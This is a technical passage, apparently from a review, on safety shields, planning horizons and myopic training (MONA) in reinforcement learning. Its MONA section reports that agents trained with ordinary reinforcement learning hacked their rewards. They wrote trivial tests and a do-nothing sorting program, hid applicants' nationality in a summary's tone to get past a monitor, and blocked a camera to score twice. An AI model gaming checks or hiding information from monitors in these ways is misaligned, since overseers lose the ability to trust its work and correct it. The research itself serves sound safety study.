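The theorem also assumes that the algorithm finds the best policy. Deep learning algorithms often stop at a policy that is better only than similar ones. In another of Carr and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to get past patrolling robots, with a reward of 1,000 at the goal, −1,000 for being caught and −1 for each step. Without a shield, the agent learned to sit in a corner the robots couldn't reach and wait for the episode to end after 100 steps. It earned −100, while the best policy earned 991. A policy can therefore be safe, idle and far from optimal even without a shield, and a perfect filter would not by itself make the agent leave the corner.

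Finally, the comparison with the best safe policy depends on what counts as safe. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a small example in which the designers tolerate an expected cost of up to 0.5. The best policy takes a risky action half of the time, which gives an expected cost of 0.5 and a reward of 0.5. A strict shield always blocks the risky action, so it rules this policy out. That may sacrifice reward unnecessarily if the risk is only that a delivery robot sometimes scrapes a kerb. Oh and colleagues, however, are concerned with catastrophic failures, for which no cost budget is acceptable.

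### Discounting, change and policies trained without the filter

The theorem is about discounted return, so which policy is optimal depends on the discount factor the designer has chosen. If γ is so low that the robot in the dock example prefers its dock to the detour, perfect training under a perfect filter won't change that, because the choice is optimal for that γ. Oh and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for their car, so a reward 100 steps away still counted for 37 percent of its value. With γ = 0.9, it would have counted for about 0.003 percent.

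The rules of the environment must also stay the same. The layout of Jin and colleagues' grids changed after training, so the agent would have had to train again. One filter can serve many tasks, as Oh and colleagues point out, but only while the dynamics and the definition of failure stay fixed.

Many engineers have a finished policy and want to add a shield without retraining. The theorem doesn't cover this case. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) gives a bound for it:

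$$J(\text{filtered policy}) \;\ge\; J(\text{original policy}) - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\delta}$$

J is the expected return. ϵ is the most by which a single action can be better or worse than the policy's usual behaviour, and δ limits how far the filter can shift the policy's action probabilities, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

In practice the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, ϵ = 1 and a small shift of δ = 0.01, it permits a loss of about 1,400. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the return is at most 100, so the bound is uninformative. If the policy is deterministic, δ becomes infinite as soon as the filter changes an action. An engineer would learn more by running the filtered policy in simulation.

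When retraining the policy isn't possible, another option is to train the filter. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, kept a fixed controller and taught a network to estimate W(x), the total squared correction that the shield will still have to make from state x onwards. Their filter keeps the usual barrier condition as a strict constraint. It adds a softer one, in which x′ is the next state and η a small tolerance:

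$$W(x') - W(x) + \lVert u - k(x)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \eta$$

A large correction now is acceptable if it reduces the expected later corrections by about as much. The filter may change a command that is safe now if following it would lead to large corrections later. An inaccurate network can cause more correction than necessary, but it can't make the filter unsafe, because the barrier condition doesn't depend on W.

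In a simulation of a quadrotor flying around two spherical obstacles, this filter reduced the average total correction by about half compared with an ordinary barrier shield. The test used 100 starting points not used in training, and three separately trained networks gave consistent results. Such a filter could also free the robot stuck behind the ellipse. But smaller corrections keep the machine closer to its original controller, so they raise the reward only if that controller was already good at earning it. The obstacles also stayed fixed throughout, and W would have to be relearned if they moved.

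## The case for keeping horizons short on purpose

A longer horizon, a value estimate and training under the shield all help an agent earn more reward in the long run, which is desirable only if the reward measures what the designers want. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Some of these exploits begin with steps that earn no reward or even a negative one. An agent with a short planning horizon has no reason to take those steps, just as it has no reason to start on a detour. Some researchers therefore treat myopia as a safeguard.

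### An agent that plans N steps ahead and acts forever

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, designed a short-time-horizon agent as one of several safety mechanisms for hypothetical machines that match or exceed people at general problem solving. The agent records what it observes and learns from this record to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions. At every time step, it uses these predictions to simulate a world that ends after N steps. It works out the policy that earns the most reward in that world,

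$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{N-1} R_{t+N}\big],$$

and takes the first action of that policy in the real world. Then it starts again with a new world of N steps, and continues like this indefinitely. Holtman calls the planning "counterfactual" because the real world doesn't end after N steps.

This is receding-horizon planning without a value estimate. Holtman keeps the horizon short to rule out certain plans, whereas engineers often do so to save computation. The agent will never develop new capabilities whose benefits come only after more than N steps. People can oversee it more easily because they don't have to work out what distant aim an odd-looking action might serve. Mistakes in the reward function also matter less at first if they concern events that can only happen in the far future.

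Holtman adds that myopia is a weakness people could exploit if they ever had to fight the agent. Myopia also makes the agent worse at its job. With N below 4, it would choose the dock over the detour.

The horizon limits what the agent aims for, but not how long the effects of its actions last. An action that earns a reward two steps from now can still do damage years later. An agent that happens to take the first step of a long, harmful plan may also go on to finish it, like the robot that starts one step along the detour. Holtman's design is theoretical, and he recommends several independent safety mechanisms for any powerful agent.

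A value estimate learned from long-run results would undo the limit of a short planning horizon, because it can take the place of a longer search. A designer who shortens the horizon for safety therefore also has to leave out such estimates.

### Somebody has to predict the long run

A short-sighted agent fails at any task that needs preparation unless the foresight comes from elsewhere. Supporters of short-sighted training argue that somebody has to predict which actions will turn out well, because a trainer can't wait a hundred years to score an action. Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves this prediction to the agent. People who don't trust the agent to pursue what they consider good can make the prediction themselves, perhaps with help from other AI systems. They approve of each action according to how useful they expect it to be, and the agent only has to find the action with the most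 approval.

The main reason to keep horizons short is that mistakes should do less harm. A small error in a reward function can make a disastrous strategy score best, and a capable agent will look for that strategy. If the agent instead chooses each action based on a person's approval, a small error in that approval is more likely to produce a slightly wrong action. An agent in a boat-racing game, for example, learned to drive in circles because that scored more points than finishing the race. A person judging each action wouldn't have approved of the circling.

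Critics think this gives up too much. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary training, the trainer can wait for a good reply before giving a high reward, and the learning algorithm then credits the email. A trainer who approves actions one at a time has to judge the email before anyone has answered it.

Critics also doubt that approval is much safer. If a supervisor approves of any action that should lead to more berries, the agent learns to take such actions, including gaining power over others, much as it would if it were rewarded for berries. Supporters answer that a supervisor who saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries would stop approving. This works only if the supervisor can tell where the agent's actions are leading.

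As a compromise, the supervisor could judge each action after watching the whole episode. But an agent that misleads the supervisor about the final result would then receive approval for every step of the deception.

### Replacing the agent's foresight with approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In its basic form, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

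$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward, r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, and later outcomes are not counted.

The approval r^A plays the same role as the value estimate in Banerjee and colleagues' planner. At the dock, if the overseer's approval for the first step of the detour exceeds 1, it outweighs the immediate loss of 1, and even an agent with a one-step horizon starts the detour. But an agent learns its Q-function from the rewards that followed its actions, whereas a MONA overseer judges an action without seeing its results, so a MONA agent can't raise its score by manipulating them.

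Farquhar and colleagues define a multi-step exploit as one that needs at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone. They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to influence all later states and rewards. MONA limits this incentive to the state and scores that directly follow the agent's action. It does not prevent the agent from gaining by deceiving the overseer with a single action.

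### Easy tests and hidden nationalities

In two of their three environments, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. Their two training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether they passed the second step's reward back to the first.

In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The score for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the program, so an agent that looked ahead could gain by writing easy tests.

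After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had produced this behaviour. Given a sorting problem, the agent wrote the same test ten times, each time with a list already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It scored highly on its own tests but badly on unseen ones. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on the unseen tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. They had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

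In the second task, the model summarised an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

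The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, while the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored nearly perfectly and its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

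The agent may have hidden the information for reasons largely unrelated to the monitor. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still hid that information in its tone. They suspect the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The result is therefore clearer evidence that an agent can learn to pass itself hidden information than that monitoring caused it to.

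### Changing the horizon in the gridworld

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, allows longer plans. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each time step subtracts 0.01. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the extra steps subtract less than 0.5, and the exploit always gives a higher total for an agent that counts every reward.

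Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon from 1 step to the full 50. They computed the approval from a policy that pushes in exactly one box, then added random errors to imitate an overseer with poorer foresight.

With exact approval, a horizon of one step was enough to produce the intended behaviour, and more agents blocked the camera as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the task but too short for the exploit. Without approval, agents also needed a longer horizon to succeed, but they hacked less than with very noisy approval.

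The success at a horizon of one step is unsurprising, because the exact approval already contained a full solution. The results for harder exploits are more informative. In a version with semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Outside a toy grid, designers don't know how many steps the easiest exploit takes, so they would have to use a low estimate.

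Farquhar and colleagues also started from a neural network that already blocked the camera in every episode, and training it with MONA removed this behaviour. So the method can remove an exploit that an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

### What happens when approval depends on results

Hacking came back when the approval depended on outcomes, even though the horizon was still a single step. In another version of the loan task, a frozen model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to steer the frozen model with the tone of its summaries, so nationality again affected the decisions. This supports the critics' warning about supervisors who wait to see how things turn out.

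MONA is far from the planning shields of Jin and colleagues and of Banerjee and colleagues, which rely on simulated outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues place approval based on simulated outcomes under the agent's own policy near the unsafe end of their scale, just before ordinary reinforcement learning. With a perfect simulator, the two would create much the same incentives.

### The price of approval

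Almost by definition, a MONA agent earns less of the measured reward than one trained to maximise its sum. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have been unlikely to approve it in advance. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because people could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm.

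How much performance the agent loses depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent behaves optimally if the approval equals the true long-run value under the best policy, and does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the value under that expert's policy. Both results measure success by the reward that the agent might otherwise exploit, and both require exact values, which no human overseer can supply.

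Farquhar and colleagues argue that even an overseer with such good foresight can benefit from letting an agent choose the actions, because judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. In both language-model tasks, the agents improved during training on the measures the designers actually cared about. The programming task is weak evidence for this claim, because only the agent was instructed to be a bad programmer, which made the overseer stronger than the agent. A direct comparison with an overseer that chooses the actions itself would be more convincing.

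The agent might also learn to impress the overseer without doing anything useful. A reader raised this worry about agents that operate a computer in the comments on a blog post, also titled *MONA*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah. The reply was that an overseer who wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu can approve going back at the next step, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. The reply also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each click. However, the reply concerned fairly weak agents, and a more persuasive agent could make the overseer's mistakes much less random.

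Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing the exact approval with a learned one. He reran the original grid experiment, built one classifier to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The table compares his best run with learned approval to the results that Farquhar and colleagues released for neural-network agents.

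| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the figures in the first two rows from the released data, so they are not a new replication. The last row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of his settings had only one run each. The agent usually failed at the task and, as Heath acknowledges, an agent that can barely push a box has little opportunity to hack. His classifiers also need examples already labelled as hacking, whereas MONA is meant for exploits that nobody recognises. The experiment leaves open whether a realistic overseer can be both safe and useful.

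### Growing capability and hidden long-term aims

Since MONA can't stop an exploit that fits into one step, each step has to be too small to do unacceptable harm. A step might be one reply in a conversation or one request to a website. The more an agent can achieve in a single step, the smaller the steps have to be. Farquhar and colleagues write that this limit on step size may be tight for strongly superhuman systems, and that its size is uncertain. Holtman's N has the same problem, because a more capable agent can do more in N steps.

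Farquhar and colleagues point out that single-step exploits are often easier to find, because the overseer has only one action to examine rather than a chain of actions that leads into unfamiliar situations. In the programming task, for example, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Anyone who reads the code can see this, and a penalty for long programs was enough to remove the agent's incentive to do it.

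Another objection is that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted reasoning. Language models learn to predict one word at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. An agent could acquire long-term aims during training and then take a single action that commits it to them. Farquhar and colleagues call this a reasonable concern and offer no guarantee against it, claiming only that MONA doesn't reward such planning. The objection applies less to Holtman's agent, whose planner looks only N steps ahead each time it chooses an action. MONA limits the horizon only during training, so the trained model may reason as far ahead as it can.

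A shorter horizon doesn't always reduce reward. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent could likewise stumble into a long exploit if the first steps happen to bring immediate reward.

### When a detour and an exploit look alike

The robot at the dock has to accept small losses before a large reward. Likewise, the agent in Camera Dropbox loses 0.01 for each step it spends blocking the camera and later earns an extra 1. A longer horizon helps a planner find both plans, but a planner that only adds up rewards cannot distinguish the first, a sensible detour, from the second, which is cheating.

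The value of a short horizon therefore depends on how well the reward and the safety rule capture what matters. On Jin and colleagues' grids, reaching the goal without a collision is almost everything a designer would care about, so a short horizon loses reward and prevents little harm. When agents were rewarded for passing their own tests, the reward left out most of what makes a program good, and the agent with foresight wrote worse programs.

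A shield can block an exploit that its designers have thought of. If the safety specification for Camera Dropbox forbade blocking the camera, the agent could plan over all 50 steps without risking this exploit. Without that rule, Oh and colleagues' theorem is a cause for concern, because the best return under a perfect filter comes from blocking the camera.

The shield can still look far ahead when the agent's planning horizon is short, because checking for collisions a hundred steps ahead gives the agent no reason to seek rewards that far away.

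In some tasks a designer can choose a horizon long enough for the agent to find the detour but too short for it to find the exploit. In the dock example, the agent needs a horizon of four steps to find the detour. If the shortest exploit took ten steps, an agent with a horizon of four to nine would find the detour and miss the exploit, unless it stumbled into the exploit's first steps. If the exploit took only three steps, any horizon long enough to find the detour would also be long enough to find the exploit. The designer would then have to correct the reward or the safety rule, or use a one-step horizon with an overseer who can see that the first step of the detour is worth taking.

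## How far the safety check must reach, and what it costs to compute

An agent with a short planning horizon may still need a shield that checks far ahead for danger. How far the shield must check depends on how early a failure becomes unavoidable, which depends on the machine and its surroundings, not on the rewards.

### The lookahead a shield needs

Suppose a shield permits an action whenever it can find a sequence of H actions, beginning with that one, that avoids failure throughout. A dead end always leads to failure, but the agent can often put it off for a while. Let T be the largest number of steps, over all dead ends, that can pass before the failure happens. An action that leads into a dead end takes one step, and the failure follows at most T steps later. The shield therefore needs

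$$H = T + 1.$$

With this lookahead, the shield blocks every action that leads into a dead end, because no sequence starting with such an action stays safe for T + 1 steps. Every action it permits leads to a state from which some policy can stay safe forever, so it will permit at least one action there too.

Suppose a vehicle moves along a row of cells. At each step it changes its speed by at most one unit, up to a top speed of 4, and then moves forward by as many cells as its new speed. It is in cell 0 at speed 4, and there is a wall in cell 6. Under full braking it moves three cells to cell 3, then two more to cell 5, and hits the wall on the third step. If the wall were in cell 7, the vehicle would stop in cell 6.

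One step earlier, the vehicle was in cell −4 at speed 4. Full braking would still have stopped it in cell 2, but it kept its speed. The table shows how a shield would classify that action at different lookaheads, assuming full braking afterwards.

| Safety lookahead | Position at the end of the check | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 0 | permits |
| 2 | cell 3 | permits |
| 3 | cell 5 | permits |
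| 4 | wall | refuses |

A shield that checks three steps ahead permits the fatal action, then finds no safe sequence at the next step. At a top speed of 4, no dead end lasts longer than three steps, so a lookahead of four is enough everywhere on this road.

In general, a vehicle that can slow down by one unit of speed per step needs a lookahead, in steps, equal to its top speed. For a real machine, the number of steps also depends on how often the shield acts. A car that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds to stop. That is about 25 steps if the shield acts every 0.1 seconds, and 125 if it acts every 0.02 seconds.

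The rule applies to shields that only search for a failure within H steps. A shield like Bastani's permits an action only if the fallback would bring the machine to rest within the lookahead, so a lookahead that is too short makes it refuse safe actions instead of permitting unsafe ones. The vehicle needs four braking steps to stop from speed 4, so with a lookahead of three, the shield would never let it reach that speed, even on an empty road.

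### Trying every sequence of actions

The most direct way to check H steps ahead is to simulate possible sequences of actions until one is safe. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe an earlier method for Atari games, *bounded prescience shielding*, that works this way. It needs a simulator of the game, and in the worst case it must try every H-step path from the current state. They note that this takes a lot of computation even for H = 5. An Atari controller allows up to 18 different actions, so five steps give almost 1.9 million sequences.

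With only three choices per step, the vehicle has 81 possible sequences for a lookahead of four steps and about 850 billion for a lookahead of 25. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the lookahead, as in Banerjee and colleagues' tree search.

Engineers can avoid the search if they already know the best way to escape. For the vehicle, the best escape is full braking, so the shield only has to simulate its fallback, as Bastani's does. The search is useful where nobody knows the best escape, for example in a game with several moving enemies.

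### Simulating in a learned model

A shield can simulate what the agent is likely to do instead of trying every sequence. *Latent shielding*, another method that Goodall and Belardinelli describe, does this with a *world model*, a neural network that learns from experience how the environment changes. The network uses a compressed description of each state, which reduces computation enough for the shield to check 15 steps ahead during training.

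Goodall and Belardinelli still consider this short-sighted. Simulating for longer would let the model's errors build up, so their method, *approximate model-based shielding*, extends the check with a *safety critic*, a value estimate that predicts the discounted cost of the violations that will follow if the agent keeps to its policy. Their shield decides on a proposed action as follows.

1. It simulates the action and then the agent's own policy, for 15 steps in total, and repeats this 512 times.
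2. To the cost of any violation in each simulation, it adds the critic's estimate for what comes afterwards.
3. It counts a simulation as safe if the total is below γ²⁹C, where C is the cost of a violation.
4. It permits the action if at least 99 percent of the simulations are safe. Otherwise it hands over to a fallback policy that has learned only to avoid violations.

The limit in the third step extends the lookahead to 30 steps. A violation at step t adds γᵗ⁻¹C to the total, so a violation at any of the first 30 steps adds at least γ²⁹C. A total below γ²⁹C should therefore mean that there was no violation in those steps.

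This reasoning is weaker for steps 16 to 30, because the critic returns an average. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the limit is about 0.75C. A simulation that ends in a state with an even chance of an imminent violation has an expected cost of about 0.5C, so it still counts as safe.

Goodall and Belardinelli also prove how many simulations the shield needs. To estimate the probability of staying safe for n steps to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of missing that margin, it needs

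$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

simulations, provided that the model's error at each step is at most ε/n. The error here is the total variation distance, the largest amount by which the model can misjudge the probability of any set of next states.

The required number of simulations, m, does not depend on the horizon n, so a longer check needs longer simulations but not more of them. At the paper's setting of ε = 0.09, 95 percent confidence requires 911 simulations. The paper uses 512, which gives about 75 percent confidence.

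The condition on the model is much harder to meet. For n = 30, the error at each step may be at most 0.003. Goodall and Belardinelli give an amount of data that is enough for a model that counts outcomes. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next cells, about 11 million trials of every action in every state are enough for 95 percent confidence. Their agents had 10 million interactions in total. The theorem is therefore a reason to think the method is sound, but its guarantee doesn't cover the shields in the experiments.

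The method was tested on five Atari games, with safety rules such as not running out of oxygen in the submarine game Seaquest. The table compares the shielded agent with the same learning algorithm without a shield.

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
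| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations by 21 to 97 percent. The shielded agent also had fewer violations in every game than a version that learned from penalties instead. Scores stayed the same or rose, probably because, as Goodall and Belardinelli suggest, these safety rules also help the agent play well.

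The shielded agent still committed thousands of violations in every game, partly because it had to learn the model, the critic and the fallback from scratch. In Enduro, it committed more violations than a standard algorithm with no safety mechanism, which had 108,000. Each figure comes from a single training run. Goodall and Belardinelli did not compare lookaheads of 15 and 30 steps, so the results support this kind of shield but don't show how much the longer check contributed.

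### Computing the safe set beforehand

Many different sequences of actions pass through the same states. On a road of 1,000 cells, the vehicle, with its five possible speeds, has only 5,000 combinations of position and speed, however far ahead the shield checks. The backward computation of the winning region works through these states instead of the sequences. This takes time linear in the size of the graph of states and moves, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

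Each round of the computation adds the states that are one step further from a forced failure, so it stops adding states after T rounds. In the review's example of a drone in the wind, the algorithm marks states that are one, two and three steps from a forced crash, while a forward search would need to look four steps ahead.

When outcomes depend on chance, there may be no finite T, because an agent can be lucky for any number of steps. For a shield that limits the risk over h steps, the algorithm computes the lowest achievable probability of failure from the same quantity for one step less:

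$$p_h(s) = \min_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{h-1}(s')$$

In unsafe states p is always 1, and in all other states p₀ is 0. The computation time is proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and h. Raising h from 20 to 100 steps therefore makes the computation take about five times as long, but the algorithm has to run only once.

The number of states is the main obstacle. If an engineer divides each variable into ten levels, every additional variable multiplies the number of states by ten. According to the review, published in November 2025, state-of-the-art methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

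Pranger and Könighofer (2026) both worked on the review, but they are more cautious in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. Their software handles each state individually, which they say restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to add methods that represent many states together.

The two statements may refer to different things. The review cites the same earlier study for the billions of states and for the practice of dropping features that don't matter for safety, such as a drone's destination. The larger number probably describes the environment before those features are dropped.

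Pranger and Könighofer's software computes the risk of every action in every state before training and stores the results. The shield then only looks up a number at run time, and a designer can try a different risk limit without repeating the computation. In one demonstration, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. The shield allowed a risk of 1 percent in one test and 0.1 percent in another, with no limit on the lookahead. With either risk limit, the agent learned quickly and seldom slipped into the lava, while the unshielded agent kept slipping in throughout training.

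The software generates the model automatically for its own grid worlds, but for other environments an engineer still has to describe the relevant dynamics in a formal language. If the environment changes, as it did in the grids of Jin and colleagues, the engineer has to update the model and compute the shield again. A forward check needs no such preparation. It examines only the states that the agent can reach from its current state, and it can take new obstacles into account as soon as the agent detects them.

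### What a longer lookahead bought

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) varied the shield's lookahead in a game based on Pacman, where the agent collects stars while avoiding moving ghosts. The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each action by the estimated probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes riskier actions less likely rather than blocking them outright. Suppose a car's sensors report an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, so the shielded car does it less often.

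A computer translates the safety rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which it evaluates when the agent acts. Checking further ahead requires a larger circuit and sensor readings from more of the surrounding cells.

| Lookahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time (s) | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
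| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | – | – |

Returns and violations are on normalised scales. Extending the safety check from one step to two reduced violations by 21 percent and raised the return by 5 percent. The third step reduced violations by another 12 percent but raised the return by only 1 percent. The fourth step made the circuit 45 times as large, and Yang and colleagues did not report its return or violations.

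A longer lookahead improved both safety and reward in this game, at least up to three steps. The exponential growth in computation comes from the circuits. The backward computation avoids this growth but needs a model of the whole game, including how the ghosts move, whereas Yang and colleagues' shield needs only rules about the agent's immediate surroundings.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested much longer lookaheads. Its shield starts with the possible transitions but not their probabilities. It counts the outcomes as the agent explores, derives a range for each probability, and recomputes the permitted actions every 1,000 episodes. It permits an action if the agent could still stay safe for h steps with at least 95 percent probability, even under the worst probabilities in those ranges. If no action qualifies, it permits those that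 are nearly as safe as the safest one.

The lookahead had a large effect in two of the five environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In "gravity", the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions.

| Lookahead h | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
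|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, the agent took the dangerous road with a lookahead of 6 steps and still took it with 75, as it did without a shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road. An engineer who had tested only lookaheads up to 75 steps could have concluded that the length didn't matter. The same mistake is possible with the robot, which returns to its dock under planning horizons of one to three steps.

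The danger on that road must come mostly near the end. If the overall risk of 40.1 percent were spread evenly over 100 steps, it would exceed the shield's 5 percent limit after about ten steps, and a shield with a lookahead of 12 would have ruled the road out.

In the gravity environment, each extension of the lookahead made the agent safer and reduced its reward. Having to learn the probabilities also lowered the reward. With h = 100 and the true probabilities, the shielded agent earned 19.86, and 4.5 percent of its episodes were unsafe. With a shield that had to learn the probabilities, the agent earned only 8.27 at nearly the same level of safety.

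In the other three environments the lookahead had little effect on safety. One of them simulates an aircraft avoiding another, and its episodes end after 20 steps, so its results are identical for every lookahead from 25 to 200.

### When the risk limit starts afresh at every step

A shield that limits the risk over the next h steps usually ignores the risks the agent has already taken. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the agent's probability of failing within four steps should be at most 10 percent. One action is risky enough that taking it twice would exceed this limit. The shield still permits it at every step, because the agent could always act safely from then on.

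These risks can add up quickly. If a shield allows a 3 percent risk over 20 steps, an agent that takes an immediate 3 percent risk at every step has about a 46 percent chance of failing within 20 steps. A longer lookahead doesn't prevent this, because the shield still assumes safe behaviour after the current action, however far ahead it checks. To prevent it, the shield would have to keep a record of past risks.

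Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that even a shield with perfect memory must sometimes either block acceptable policies or let unacceptable ones through. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the designer accepts a 50 percent risk of death. An acceptable policy can then take the fatal action in one room but not in both. The shield cannot enforce this limit exactly, because it sees the agent in only one room and cannot tell what it would have done in the other.

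The proposed solution is a shield that sets in advance which risks to allow. It starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then checks the choices agents made, whether recorded in earlier logs or observed in the episodes it has just supervised, and permits each one if the total risk stays within the limit. In the example, it would permit the fatal action in whichever room came up first and block it in the other.

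In one drone delivery task with a risk limit of 20 percent, a classical shield that permits only the safest actions let a reward-seeking agent take 21 percent of the actions it chose. The shield built from logs allowed 66 percent of them and stayed within the limit. The version that learned while supervising the agent allowed 54 percent.

Heck and colleagues measured how many decisions per second each shield could make on one processor core, including simulation time. None of these shields has a limited lookahead, and computing the minimum risks beforehand took less than a second in every case.

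| Model | States | Classical shield | Built from logs | Built during operation | Extra memory, built during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 2,700 | 2,100 | 1,800 | 72 MB |
| Power management | 797 | 2,900 | 2,300 | 1,600 | 362 MB |
| Drone, smaller model | 1,859 | 2,700 | 1,600 | 700 | 432 MB |
| Drone, larger model | 87,000 | 2,200 | 1,800 | 900 | 99 MB |

The classical shield was only slightly slower with 87,000 states than with 15, because most of its computation was already done. Even the slowest shield took about 1.4 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for most robots. But these models are small, and the shield that learns during operation slows down in proportion to the length of an episode.

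That shield must also wait until an episode ends to add new permissions. Heck and colleagues show that updating it after every step could permit an unsafe policy, even though each version of the shield would be safe by itself. In the example, the shield could permit the fatal action in whichever room the agent entered, and the agent would then die every time.

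## When prediction errors and cautious verification make longer horizons worse

Looking further ahead can do more harm than good, even when a faster computer makes it possible for a shield or a planner. A safety guarantee has to cover everything the surroundings might do, and the number of possibilities grows with every step. Predictions of reward usually come from an imperfect model, and a longer plan gives the model's errors more influence.

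### Everything a moving obstacle might do

To guarantee safety around moving obstacles, Jin and colleagues write, their shield would have to predict every cell that an obstacle might occupy. Suppose an obstacle can move by at most one cell per step, in four directions. After k steps it can be in any cell within k moves of its starting point. These cells form a diamond, and their number is

$$2k^2 + 2k + 1.$$

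The table also gives the number for an obstacle that starts in the centre of a 7-by-7 grid, where the edges eventually cut off the diamond.

| Steps ahead | Cells on an unlimited grid | Cells on a 7-by-7 grid | Share of the 7-by-7 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 10% |
| 2 | 13 | 13 | 27% |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 51% |
| 4 | 41 | 37 | 76% |
| 5 | 61 | 45 | 92% |
| 6 | 85 | 49 | 100% |

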